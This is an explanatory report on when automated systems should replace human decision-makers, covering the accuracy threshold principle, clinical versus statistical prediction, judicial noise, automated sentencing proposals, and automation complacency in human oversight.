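# When should a machine replace a human decision-maker? The accuracy threshold principle and its limits

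## The principle and the terms needed to discuss it

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions that people would otherwise make, or to advise the people who make them. Lenders, employers and advertisers adopted it early, and governments followed. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes officials using statistical predictions about individuals in pretrial detention, child maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility. In many of these settings a person still reads the prediction and decides. A long-running question in the ethics of computing is when a machine should replace that person.

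One answer is that a computer should make a decision whenever it is more likely than the available human to decide well. This claim has no established name, so this report uses "accuracy threshold principle". Let *p*<sub>C</sub> be the probability that the computer decides a case well, and *p*<sub>H</sub> the same probability for the person who would otherwise decide it. Under the principle, the computer should decide whenever *p*<sub>C</sub> > *p*<sub>H</sub>.

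The test compares the computer's accuracy with that of the person it would replace, so getting 60% of cases right is enough if the person gets 55% right, but 99% is too low if the person gets 99.5% right. That person is whoever would otherwise make the decision, such as the doctor on duty, not the best specialist in the country. The principle does not define "decide well", and much of the disagreement about it is over what those words mean.

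The legal scholar Cass Sunstein states something close to the principle in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025). He writes that people who want the correct decision "should rely on the better decider", but that someone who enjoys deciding, or likes the responsibility, may rationally prefer to decide anyway. This exception fits choices people make for themselves but applies poorly to decisions about others, which the principle also covers. A judge's enjoyment of judging, for example, is a poor reason for a defendant to put up with more mistakes.

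Tennis shows why the accuracy threshold principle can seem obvious. A ball lands in or out, and for most of the sport's history line judges made the call by eye. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares professional officials' calls with those of Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras that reconstructs where the ball landed. It covers balls landing within 100 mm of a line, at tournaments where players could not yet appeal to the system. Officials made about 14 mistakes per 100 such balls, wrongly calling 5.61 "in" and 8.28 "out".

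The study treats Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, so it gives no error rate for the machine, but a rough one can be worked out from the average error of 3.6 mm that Hawk-Eye reports. The balls in question land in a band 200 mm wide, 100 mm on each side of the line, and they spread fairly evenly across it. An error of 3.6 mm changes the call only for balls in a 3.6 mm strip of that band, or about 2 in 100. If the company's figure is roughly right, the machine is much more accurate than the human officials. ATP Tour's *Wimbledon embraces live electronic line calling* (2024) reported that the tournament handed the "out" and "fault" calls to the technology from 2025, "seeking maximum accuracy in our officiating". A line call only has to establish where the ball landed, so it is hard to find a reason to prefer the less reliable observer.

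Wimbledon's change is an example of replacement, in which the machine's output is the decision and no person approves each call. In advisory use, the machine recommends and a person decides. Tennis had earlier used a system between the two. From 2006, officials made the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading, and the system overturned a mistake only if a player challenged it. Players didn't challenge most mistakes, and Almog and colleagues found that about 9 wrong calls per 100 close balls stood.

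The accuracy threshold principle is about replacing human decision-makers. Someone can welcome a computer's advice in every courtroom and hospital and still reject the principle, because a person is free to refuse advice. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) examines AI tools that "replace, rather than merely assist" appeal judges because this stronger proposal brings out the values at stake more forcefully.

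### What it means for a computer to decide

One objection to the principle is that computers cannot make decisions at all, so it has nothing to apply to. The philosopher James Moor (1979) discussed this objection in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, where he distinguished a narrow and a broad sense of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select a course of action, however the selection comes about. A person who picks any card during a card trick has decided in this sense. The broad sense also includes the process that leads to the selection. For example, a checkers player considers the possible moves, weighs their advantages and disadvantages, and selects one on that basis. In these terms, the objection is that computers decide only in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does.

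Moor's counterexample was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms represented features of the arrangement of pieces. It played many games, some against itself, and adjusted the weights of the terms based on which features mattered. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a human champion. Moor considered this a clear case of deciding in the broad sense, since a human player could use the same polynomial, only more slowly. He also didn't think deciding has to be conscious, since drivers make complicated choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

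The principle requires only a selection that someone can compare with a person's, and the narrow sense provides one. Readers who believe that real evaluation requires understanding will probably not find the checkers example persuasive, but the principle does not depend on their agreement.

Another objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide, which depends on position and authority. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election. The public uses the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision-maker. People can delegate power to a computer in the same way, and Moor stressed that in doing so they delegate control.

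This distinction shows that the principle is a strong claim, because it treats greater ability as sufficient grounds for a transfer of power. That may well be right for line judging, but a losing candidate who would have governed better has no claim to the presidency. A large part of the dispute is whether a bail hearing or a diagnosis is more like the line call or more like the presidency.

### Prediction, action and goal

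A decision in a hospital or a court usually involves predictions, an action, and a goal or balance of goals. Suppose a patient has cancer of the larynx. Surgery gives a 70% chance of surviving five years but takes away the patient's natural voice, while radiotherapy gives a 60% chance and preserves it. (The numbers are invented.) The two percentages are predictions, and choosing a treatment is an action. The balance of goals is how much survival matters to this patient compared with speech. A computer could get both percentages exactly right and still recommend the wrong treatment, because it ranked the options by survival alone and the patient, a singer, would accept a lower chance of survival to keep their voice.

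*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) raised this worry about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. McDougall argued that if the value judgements inside such a system are fixed and hidden, medicine risks moving back towards paternalism, with the patient's own aims left out. She thought a system that responded to each patient's values could instead help doctors and patients decide together.

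Mitchell and colleagues separate the same elements in general terms. People must choose the overall goal, the set of available actions, and the outcome to predict before anyone can measure how good the predictions are. Any of these choices can be wrong even when the predictions are excellent. A college that admits students by their predicted grades reduces the purposes of higher education to one number. A lender that considers only whether to grant or refuse a loan will never offer a longer one at lower interest, however well it forecasts repayment.

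People can also easily credit a computer with more of a decision than it made. In one of Moor's examples, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

These distinctions suggest a division of labour in which people set goals and computers pursue them. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, a student essay by Alrawashdeh (2023), illustrates this with sport. The governing body makes "original" decisions when it writes the rules, and the referee makes "derivative" ones when applying them. Hawk-Eye's decisions are clearly derivative. Moor also wanted people to keep choosing the basic goals, whatever else they delegated.

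The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that values are so intertwined with computer decision-making that the choice of values cannot be kept away from computers. The larynx case gives this some support, because any single ranking of the two treatments already contains a judgement about what a voice is worth, even if no programmer wrote one down.

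### Clear and fuzzy standards

Applying the principle requires finding out whether the human or the machine decides better, and how to do that depends on the decision. Moor described two extremes, with many cases between them. Under clear standards, an observer can mark every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Choosing which horse to back is an example, because the horse either wins or loses. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to mark. Choosing a career is like this for many people, because someone who becomes a moderately happy dentist will never learn how life as a teacher would have gone.

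When standards are clear, a track record is enough. If a bettor regularly picks winners in varied conditions, it hardly matters whether they can explain how, and a good explanation does not make up for regularly picking losers. Reasons become important only when the record is missing or nobody trusts it. Checkers also has clear standards, but only for whole games. It may be impossible to grade a single move, but it is clear whether a series of moves wins the game. Even so, Moor thought one victory over a champion proved little, and asked for a substantial record against a variety of opponents.

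When the standard for a correct decision is fuzzy, there is no record of accuracy to check. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and judge whether the answer is sound. Justifications matter more in such cases because they are most of the available evidence.

A computer can sometimes supply them. Moor's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and could report which rules had led to its advice. A physician could therefore check a recommendation without knowing the program's overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its therapy recommendations acceptable. That figure measures agreement with experts, who disagreed with each other about some cases. It is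 weaker evidence than a count of patients cured, and it could not easily have shown that MYCIN was better than the experts, because their opinion was the standard.

Sometimes the human and the machine do not share a definition of correctness. *From prediction to execution*, a review of AI tactical models in badminton, illustrates this with coaching. Everyone in the sport accepts the definition used by a line-calling system, but a coach may not share the one built into a system that recommends tactics.

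A written rule does not guarantee a clear standard either. Alrawashdeh classes judges with referees, as people who apply rules that others have made, while Moor counts judicial decisions among the fuzzy ones. Both can be right, because a judge may be bound by a statute and still reach a verdict that competent lawyers would rate differently. For such decisions, *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub> have no agreed values, and the principle cannot be applied until somebody defines a good decision.

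### Counting errors

Where the standards are clear, a few terms from statistics describe how well a decision-maker performs. In another invented example, 100 people take a screening test for a disease, and doctors later establish who had it.

| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the test** | 8 (correct) | 9 (false positives) | 17 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 (false negatives) | 81 (correct) | 83 |
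| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases judged correctly. If a test flags 8 of 10 sick people and clears 81 of 90 healthy people, its accuracy is 89%. A *false positive* is a case wrongly flagged, such as a healthy person told they have a disease. A *false negative* is a case wrongly passed over, such as a sick person sent home. The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the condition, which is 10% in this example.

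The base rate strongly affects what the results mean. The test catches eight of the ten sick people and clears 90% of the healthy ones, yet more than half of the people it flags are healthy, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. A low base rate can also make accuracy misleading. A "test" that cleared everybody without examining them would be right 90 times out of 100, one more than the real test, but would find no disease. Anyone who takes "more likely to decide well" to mean "more accurate" would have to prefer this test to the real one.

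So the total number of mistakes is not enough, and it helps to know the *error profile*, meaning how the mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives. If an "out" call counts as a flag, tennis officials made 8.28 false positives (wrong "out" calls) and 5.61 false negatives (wrong "in" calls) per 100 close balls. Error counts don't show how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

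Accuracy also rests on assumptions about the cases. Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard measures score each decision separately and treat everyone alike, so every wrongful refusal of a loan counts the same. But refusing one member of a family a loan may leave another unable to repay theirs, and refusing a loan for an education probably does more damage than refusing one for a holiday home.

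People who agree on what these terms mean still disagree about the principle. Its defenders hold that the person or the machine should decide, whichever is more likely to be right. Others would use the machine's advice but leave the final say with a person, even when the machine has the better record. Still others hold that some decisions should stay with people however accurate machines become.

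## The case for letting the more accurate decision-maker decide

The simplest argument for the accuracy threshold principle uses expected value, which is the average result of a choice over many repetitions. Suppose a right decision gains *V* and a wrong one loses *L*. Someone who decides correctly with probability *p* can expect

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(*V* + *L*) − *L*.

Subtracting the human's figure from the computer's leaves

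(*p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>H</sub>)(*V* + *L*).

As long as a right decision is better than a wrong one, *V* + *L* is positive, and letting the computer decide has the higher expected value exactly when *p*<sub>C</sub> > *p*<sub>H</sub>. The stakes change only the size of the difference in expected value. On this argument, using the worse decision-maker loses the most expected value in the gravest decisions, which are the ones many people want a person to make.

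The derivation needs four assumptions:

1. All errors are equally bad. The formula has a single *L*, so a missed cancer and a false alarm count as the same loss.
2. The comparison is sound. Both probabilities have to describe the same kind of case, and the case now awaiting a decision has to be of that kind.
3. The only options are the human alone and the machine alone. A doctor who reads the machine's output might be right more often than either, and the formula has no place for that doctor.
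4. The way a decision is made has no value of its own. A hearing or an explanation counts only if it changes the result.

Most objections to the principle deny one of these assumptions. A defender can admit that each one fails in some cases and still think they hold closely enough, in enough cases, to justify giving many decisions to whichever decision-maker is more accurate.

Expected value is an average, but it matters even to a patient who will have only one operation. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) illustrate this in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* with a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette but allows to choose the gun. One revolver has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. The prisoner will pull the trigger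 only once, but the choice still matters because the second gun gives him a five in six chance of living and the first gives him one in six.

Knowing which average applies is harder. Grove and Meehl consider the chance that Meehl himself, then 75, would die within a year. Insurance tables give a figure for men of his age. His damaged heart valve raises it, while his daily five-mile walk and having quit smoking lower it. Each group he belongs to has its own correct figure. The same is true of *p*<sub>C</sub>. A program might be right about 90% of all patients but only 60% of those with a rare complication, so for a patient with that complication, 90% is the wrong number to compare with the doctor's accuracy.

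### Experts against formulas

The principle would have little use if people always decided better than machines. Psychologists and sociologists have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly using formulas much simpler than modern AI. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but left a sizeable share of cases undecided. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail.

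In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict new students' grades. The counsellors interviewed each student and had the results of personality, interest and aptitude tests. Their predictions were compared with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The equation was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

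Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gathered about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with statistical ones. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including medical diagnosis, success in job training and parole violations. It counted one method as better only if the gap was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. Formulas were more accurate by that margin in 64 studies and experts in 8, while the other 64 were roughly even. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

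The design favoured the experts. Both sides made predictions about the same people, and the experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. Grove and Meehl looked for a type of work that people do better, but the experts' eight wins were not concentrated in any one field. Professional training and experience made almost no difference.

They also argue that ties should go to the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Cost is a sensible reason to prefer the formula, but it is separate from the accuracy threshold principle, which does not settle cases where *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub> are equal.

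Grove and Meehl argue that when people's freedom, health and careers are at stake, using the less accurate method is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They are writing about predictions, so someone could accept this and still want a person to choose the goals and the action. But by their argument, professionals have little excuse for trusting their own forecasts over more accurate ones.

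Formulas typically have a modest advantage over clinicians. Conversable Economist quotes Sunstein's figures for the median study, in which formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. Over 100,000 decisions, that difference amounts to 5,000 more right answers, worth 5,000(*V* + *L*) in the terms of the derivation, though it may not mean much to one patient.

Later reviews have found more mixed results, at least in medicine. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, compared how well doctors and prediction models forecast patients' outcomes. They looked mainly at *discrimination*, the ability to give higher risks to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who do not.

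| | Formula better | No clear difference | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 64 (47%) | 64 (47%) | 8 (6%) |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues, 124 comparisons | 31 (25%) | 58 (47%) | 35 (28%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Grove and colleagues sorted studies by the size of the gap and Colunga-Lozano and colleagues sorted comparisons by statistical significance. Still, a doctor who read only the second row would have no reason to defer to models in general. The models did have better *calibration*. When a well-calibrated model gives many patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the outcome. But only four studies compared calibration, and Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of their 41 studies at high risk of bias.

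Predictions of crime follow the older pattern. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies covering 45,673 judgments. Risk assessment tools, which score how likely a person is to reoffend, predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than people judging without a set method. The result held after they allowed for weaknesses in the studies. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general presumption that the machine is more accurate, so *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub> have to be measured separately for each kind of decision.

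### Overruling the formula

Professionals often reply that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl find this evasive. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him, so it has to follow one method.

Meehl invented the best example for letting the person overrule the equation. An equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Then a researcher learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The researcher should obviously ignore the equation. Experts like this example because they believe they often see something comparable in their own cases.

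Grove and Meehl reply that only the cases where the expert and the formula disagree can show which is more accurate. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 cases. If the expert is right in 12 of the other 20 and the formula in 8, the expert is right in four more cases overall. Since experts rarely come out ahead in the studies, they must usually be wrong when they depart from the formula. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to depart from it, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a broken leg limits mobility. A parole board's hunch about a prisoner's character is harder to verify, and it is less clear what the hunch predicts.

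Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this argument. Some disagreements with the formula are deliberate overrides, and others arise because the expert weighs the same facts carelessly. The careless ones could outnumber and hide a smaller set of overrides that are usually correct. The most accurate arrangement would then be the formula plus a person who overrules it rarely, on clear evidence, and a principle that chooses between human alone and machine alone would leave out the best option. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

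### Noise

Grove and Meehl argue that simple formulas beat trained experts mainly because people give facts poor weights and apply those weights inconsistently. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted an equation that imitated that clinician's ratings. Every equation predicted the patients' psychiatric diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because it weighted the test scores as the clinician tended to, but did so the same way each time. The improvement was small, but 15 studies on various tasks have reproduced it.

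In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein (2021), call this kind of variability *noise*. Bias is the average of a set of errors, and noise is how much they vary. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it is noisy.

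In the best-known example, a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, and Kahneman reports that two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. In an interview with Sunstein published by the University of Chicago, the host says the judges unanimously agreed to impose prison in only three of the 16 cases. Sunstein calls this a lottery, in which a defendant's punishment depends on which judge they get.

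One person can also judge the same case differently at different times. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* cites pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice. The correlation between their first and second ratings was only 0.63, where identical ratings would have given 1.

Judges given a short description of an imaginary crime may not consider it carefully, so the 1981 figures could overstate the noise in real courts. In studies of real sentences, no two cases are identical, so some of the variation will be justified. According to the University of Cambridge, a doctoral student named Uhl tried to avoid both problems by using Poland's judicial exam. Several hundred candidates spend six hours on the same detailed case, and they have every reason to try hard.

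Noise adds to error even when it averages out. Suppose the just sentence for a crime is five years, and half of the judges give three years while the other half give seven. The average is perfect, but every defendant gets a sentence that is two years off, and one person's extra two years do nothing to correct another's leniency. A common way to measure error is to square each miss and take the average. By that measure,

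total error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the sentences. For these judges the total is 0² + 2² = 4. A program that gave everyone six years would score 1² + 0² = 1. It would be more biased than the judges and still closer to the just sentence in every case.

### Thomsen's argument for automated sentencing

The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues from considerations like these to a proposal for replacement. A program would take in the facts of a case, and the court would carry out the sentence it produced. His argument has five premises:

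1. A well-designed program will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. Coming closest to the just sentence is a moral reason to use a method.
3. There is therefore a moral reason to use the program.
4. Courts ought to use whichever method the balance of reasons favours.
5. If there is a reason for a method and all else is equal, the balance of reasons favours it.

He concludes that, all else equal, courts ought to use a well-designed program for sentencing.

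Thomsen supports the first premise by pointing out that people are bad at weighing many factors at once and tend to fall back on mental shortcuts, while a program can calculate the result and will not vary at random. His program would still depend on judges for some inputs. It could give mitigating circumstances a fixed weight, but a judge would have to say whether there were any. If two judges disagreed about that, the same program would produce different sentences, so some of the noise would remain.

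The premise also assumes that a just sentence exists, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Thomsen suggests weighting each theory by the probability that it is true. If three theories have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25% and recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison, the weighted average is about 101 days. He notes that a real version would be more complicated because several theories treat punishing too much as worse than punishing too little. The program's sentences could then be compared with the weighted average, but a critic who rejects the probabilities will not agree that matching it counts as accuracy.

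The argument is valid, and most of the disagreement is over "all else equal". The first three premises establish only that there is *a* reason to use the program. The fifth turns that reason into a verdict by supposing that nothing weighs on the other side. Thomsen says so openly, and accepts that an opponent needs only to find a competing reason. He then tries to remove three candidates:

- **Privacy.** The program would need no more information about an offender than a judge does.
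- **Transparency.** The state could publish the code. If the program were too complicated to follow, that would be because the theory of just sentencing behind it was complicated, and a judge applying the same theory would be no easier to follow. People's stated reasons for their decisions are often inaccurate anyway.
- **Bias.** If the theory led to harsher sentences for a disadvantaged group, it would do so in a judge's hands too.

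The last two replies compare the program with a judge who applies the same theory. Real judges don't work from one explicit theory, and some may soften a harsh rule when they see whom it hurts. Thomsen eventually acknowledges this point. He wants people to write the program by hand, because past sentences are a poor guide to just sentences. But he fears that politicians would make it too severe, so he doubts that courts should try the idea.

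### The existing system as the rival

Thomsen's first premise compares the program with human judges, whose decisions are noisy. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao defends this comparison. As *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* summarises his view, computers in sentencing should be judged by whether they improve on the system courts have now, and it is unfair to compare them with an ideal that no court has ever reached.

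This is a useful corrective, since critics can easily list a machine's faults without asking whether people share them. A satire in Behavioral Scientist imagines a world in which algorithms have always made the decisions and someone proposes bringing in humans, who are biased and inconsistent and whose training data nobody can inspect.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* objects that nobody can recognise an improvement without some idea of what the system should be improving towards. This is only partly true of noise. Chiao's own proposal, in *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), is an algorithm that predicts what a judge in the same jurisdiction would consider a proportionate sentence. Suppose it gave each offender the average of the sentences that judges would give in that case. We could be sure that its squared error was lower than the judges' average squared error without knowing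 the just sentence, because averaging would remove the noise and leave the bias unchanged.

The ideal does matter if the aim is to count right decisions. If the just sentence in the earlier example is three years, the judges who give three years or seven have a total error of 2² + 2² = 8, while a program that always gave five years would score 4. Yet half of the judges are exactly right, and the program never is. The program has the lower total error but is right less often, and "more likely to decide well" fits the second measure. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* raises a related worry, that algorithms trained on past sentences run into serious trouble if those sentences differ from the ones courts ought to have given.

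### Moor's maxims and the driverless car

Moor's defence of computer decision-making depends on more than accuracy. He thought people should ask in each situation whether a computer or a person would better serve human goals and values, and that people should set the most basic of those goals themselves. He reached this view by rejecting three rules that seem reasonable.

The first is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. Moor saw its appeal, since letting a computer decide which shoe someone should put on first in the morning would make life worse, even if the computer decided competently. But he thought that if a computer's diagnoses and treatments would save many lives, saving them outweighed people's wish to make the medical decisions themselves.

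The next rule is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples were factory work and long space journeys. Some jobs are so dull or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a machine than to make a person do them.

Moor's view departs from the accuracy threshold principle in both cases. He thinks people should keep the decision about the shoe even if a computer is better at it, because making such choices has a value of its own. He also thinks a computer should make the decision about the factory even though it is worse at it. Accuracy is a large part of what Moor wanted people to weigh, but the principle is a good approximation to his view only when the other considerations are minor.

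His last rule is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He called it the most reasonable of the three, but offered a counterexample that was imaginary in 1979. In it, computers drive with far fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of people a year, but the accident rate rises sharply whenever a person overrides the computer. Moor argued that in that case it would be better to make overriding practically impossible.

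Waymo's robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the company's own analyses have found that the cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If those analyses are right, the part of Moor's example about fewer injuries has come true, at least on the trips the cars have made.

A machine with a good average record can still do badly in some situations. Suppose driverless cars did well overall but sometimes drove into freeway construction closures, so a regulator barred them from freeways. Their average over all miles could not show whether they were safer than human drivers at those closures, just as a program's record with all patients cannot show how well it handles a rare complication. But if the cars were safer on freeways overall, the ban might cause injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers.

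Such a ban would also be an override, but a different kind from the one Moor had in mind. He imagined a person taking control during a trip, which could be fatal. The regulator would withdraw permission for a whole class of trips and leave the rest alone. Low crash rates could support taking the steering wheel away from passengers, but they are no reason for regulators to give up the power to stop the cars.

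## The view that a person should keep the final say

A regulator who can bar driverless cars from freeways controls a whole class of trips. Many people want closer control when a decision affects someone's liberty, health or income. They want the machine to advise and a person to decide each case.

One reason to give a person the final say is that they may have information the machine lacks. A program that assesses disability claims has only the form, while a caseworker who meets the claimant may notice that he can't read it. People can also catch errors that no competent person would make, such as refusing a pension because someone typed 2061 instead of 1961 as a year of birth. A person can also be held accountable for the decision. If a refusal was wrong, the claimant can ask the official for reasons, and a superior can overrule or discipline that official.

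Human oversight of algorithms also appeals to governments because it seems to offer both consistency and flexibility. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that judges, police officers and social workers have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances, and that these duties conflict. The algorithm is supposed to provide the consistency, and the official who oversees it the flexibility.

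Having someone who answers for a decision may be valuable regardless of its effect on accuracy. But the claims about missing information and odd failures are about accuracy. If they are true, a person with the machine's advice should be right more often than the machine alone. Whether this happens depends on what the person does when they disagree with the machine.

Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a person gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will be right in 72 cases, only the machine in 18, only the person in 8, and neither in 2. A person who always follows the machine gets 90 right. One who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements gets 85, and one who overruled it only in the 8 cases where the person alone is right would get 98. Giving a person the final say improves on the machine's accuracy only if more than half of the overrides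 are correct.

### The machine's output as one reason among others

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how someone in this position ought to reason. He starts with a view he rejects, which he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, someone who knows that a system is more reliable than they are should replace their own reasons with its output. The argument for it rests on the system's track record. If the machine is better, mixing in your own opinion will tend to lower the result's accuracy towards your own, as random overruling did in the example.

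Lange objects that even a very reliable system can miss something the user knows, and that users are tempted to assume, because of its good record, that it has considered everything. Human experts often hesitate or become incoherent when they are out of their depth, but a machine's output may contain no such warning signs. The user also gives up their own reasons without getting new ones, so a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis does not understand the reasons for it.

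Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* account, in which the output is one reason that the user weighs along with the others. In practice, he thinks people should strongly defer to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
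- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to the accuracy threshold principle than the name "total evidence" suggests, because the user defers when none of the four conditions holds, even if their own reading of the same facts points the other way. The last condition covers cases like Meehl's broken leg, but a parole board could defend almost any hunch by saying the formula had plausibly left it out, so a lot depends on how strictly people apply the condition.

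Lange thinks few current systems meet the demands of his account, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. He also argues that following it would protect professionals from losing their skills, because they would have to stay engaged enough to notice when one of the conditions held. The account does require this, but research on supervising machines gives reasons to doubt that people would do it.

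### Automation complacency

*Automation complacency* is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop checking it. It could affect a benefits officer who has to approve every decision by a program that makes one mistake in 500 claims.

1. At first she checks every claim carefully. At 40 claims a day, she will work for about two and a half weeks, on average, before she meets a mistake.
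2. Checking takes effort and almost always confirms the program's output, so she comes to trust it.
3. She turns her attention to work that seems to need it more. Complacency is worse when people have other tasks competing for their attention.
4. A mistaken decision arrives, looking like all the others, and she approves it.
5. Because she no longer decides claims herself, her skills fade. Even when something prompts her to look closely, she is less likely to see what is wrong or know how to fix it.

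This can happen even to a diligent officer. Research on aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control has found complacency in experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Adding a second supervisor may not help either, because people who share a task tend to put less effort into it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983, which is that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. A related problem is *automation bias*, in which people follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or fail to act because it gave no alert. Green cites police in London who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they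 were.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which supervision failed completely. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian, the first recorded such death. The employee at the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and had been looking down since about six seconds before the collision. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its programmers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so for the next 4.1 seconds it misclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly the time a person needs to react.

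A person is supposed to catch odd failures like this one. The employee was inattentive, but the design of the job made inattention likely, and the warning came too late to help. The employee still bore criminal and civil liability. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The argument that advisory use leaves someone to answer for the result is much weaker if that person had little real control.

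More involvement would give the person more control. Someone who answers the machine's questions throughout the process can also see more of how it reached its output. But Chiodo and colleagues think that after many such exchanges, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. When a person only approves or rejects a finished output, their part in the decision is easy to identify, but they may have no idea how the machine reached it.

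Some measures seem to reduce over-reliance. People can record their own decision before they see the machine's, and in one experiment, participants who had to account for their accuracy showed less automation bias. Employers can also plant errors to keep supervisors alert. If this works, it does so by making the machine seem less reliable than it is, because people watch unreliable machines more closely.

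### A higher bar than the principle

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues use this research to argue that, as a rule, algorithmic tools should not make high-stakes decisions unless they make considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. If a tool is nearly perfect, it hardly matters that its supervisor has stopped paying attention.

Under the accuracy threshold principle, a program that makes four mistakes in 100 cases should replace an expert who makes five. Zerilli and colleagues would wait for a much better program. They would apply the same test to each part of a larger decision, so a border agency could automate passport checks once a machine did them almost perfectly, and leave the search for drugs to people and dogs.

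They make an exception for tools that are obviously mediocre, as long as a person still makes the decision. A weak crime forecast might draw on data that no judge could process, and a judge would be unlikely to trust it blindly. Oddly, this makes fairly good tools the most dangerous, because they are reliable enough that people stop watching for errors but still make mistakes that matter. A tool can also become dangerous in this way as its makers improve it, without anyone changing how they supervise it.

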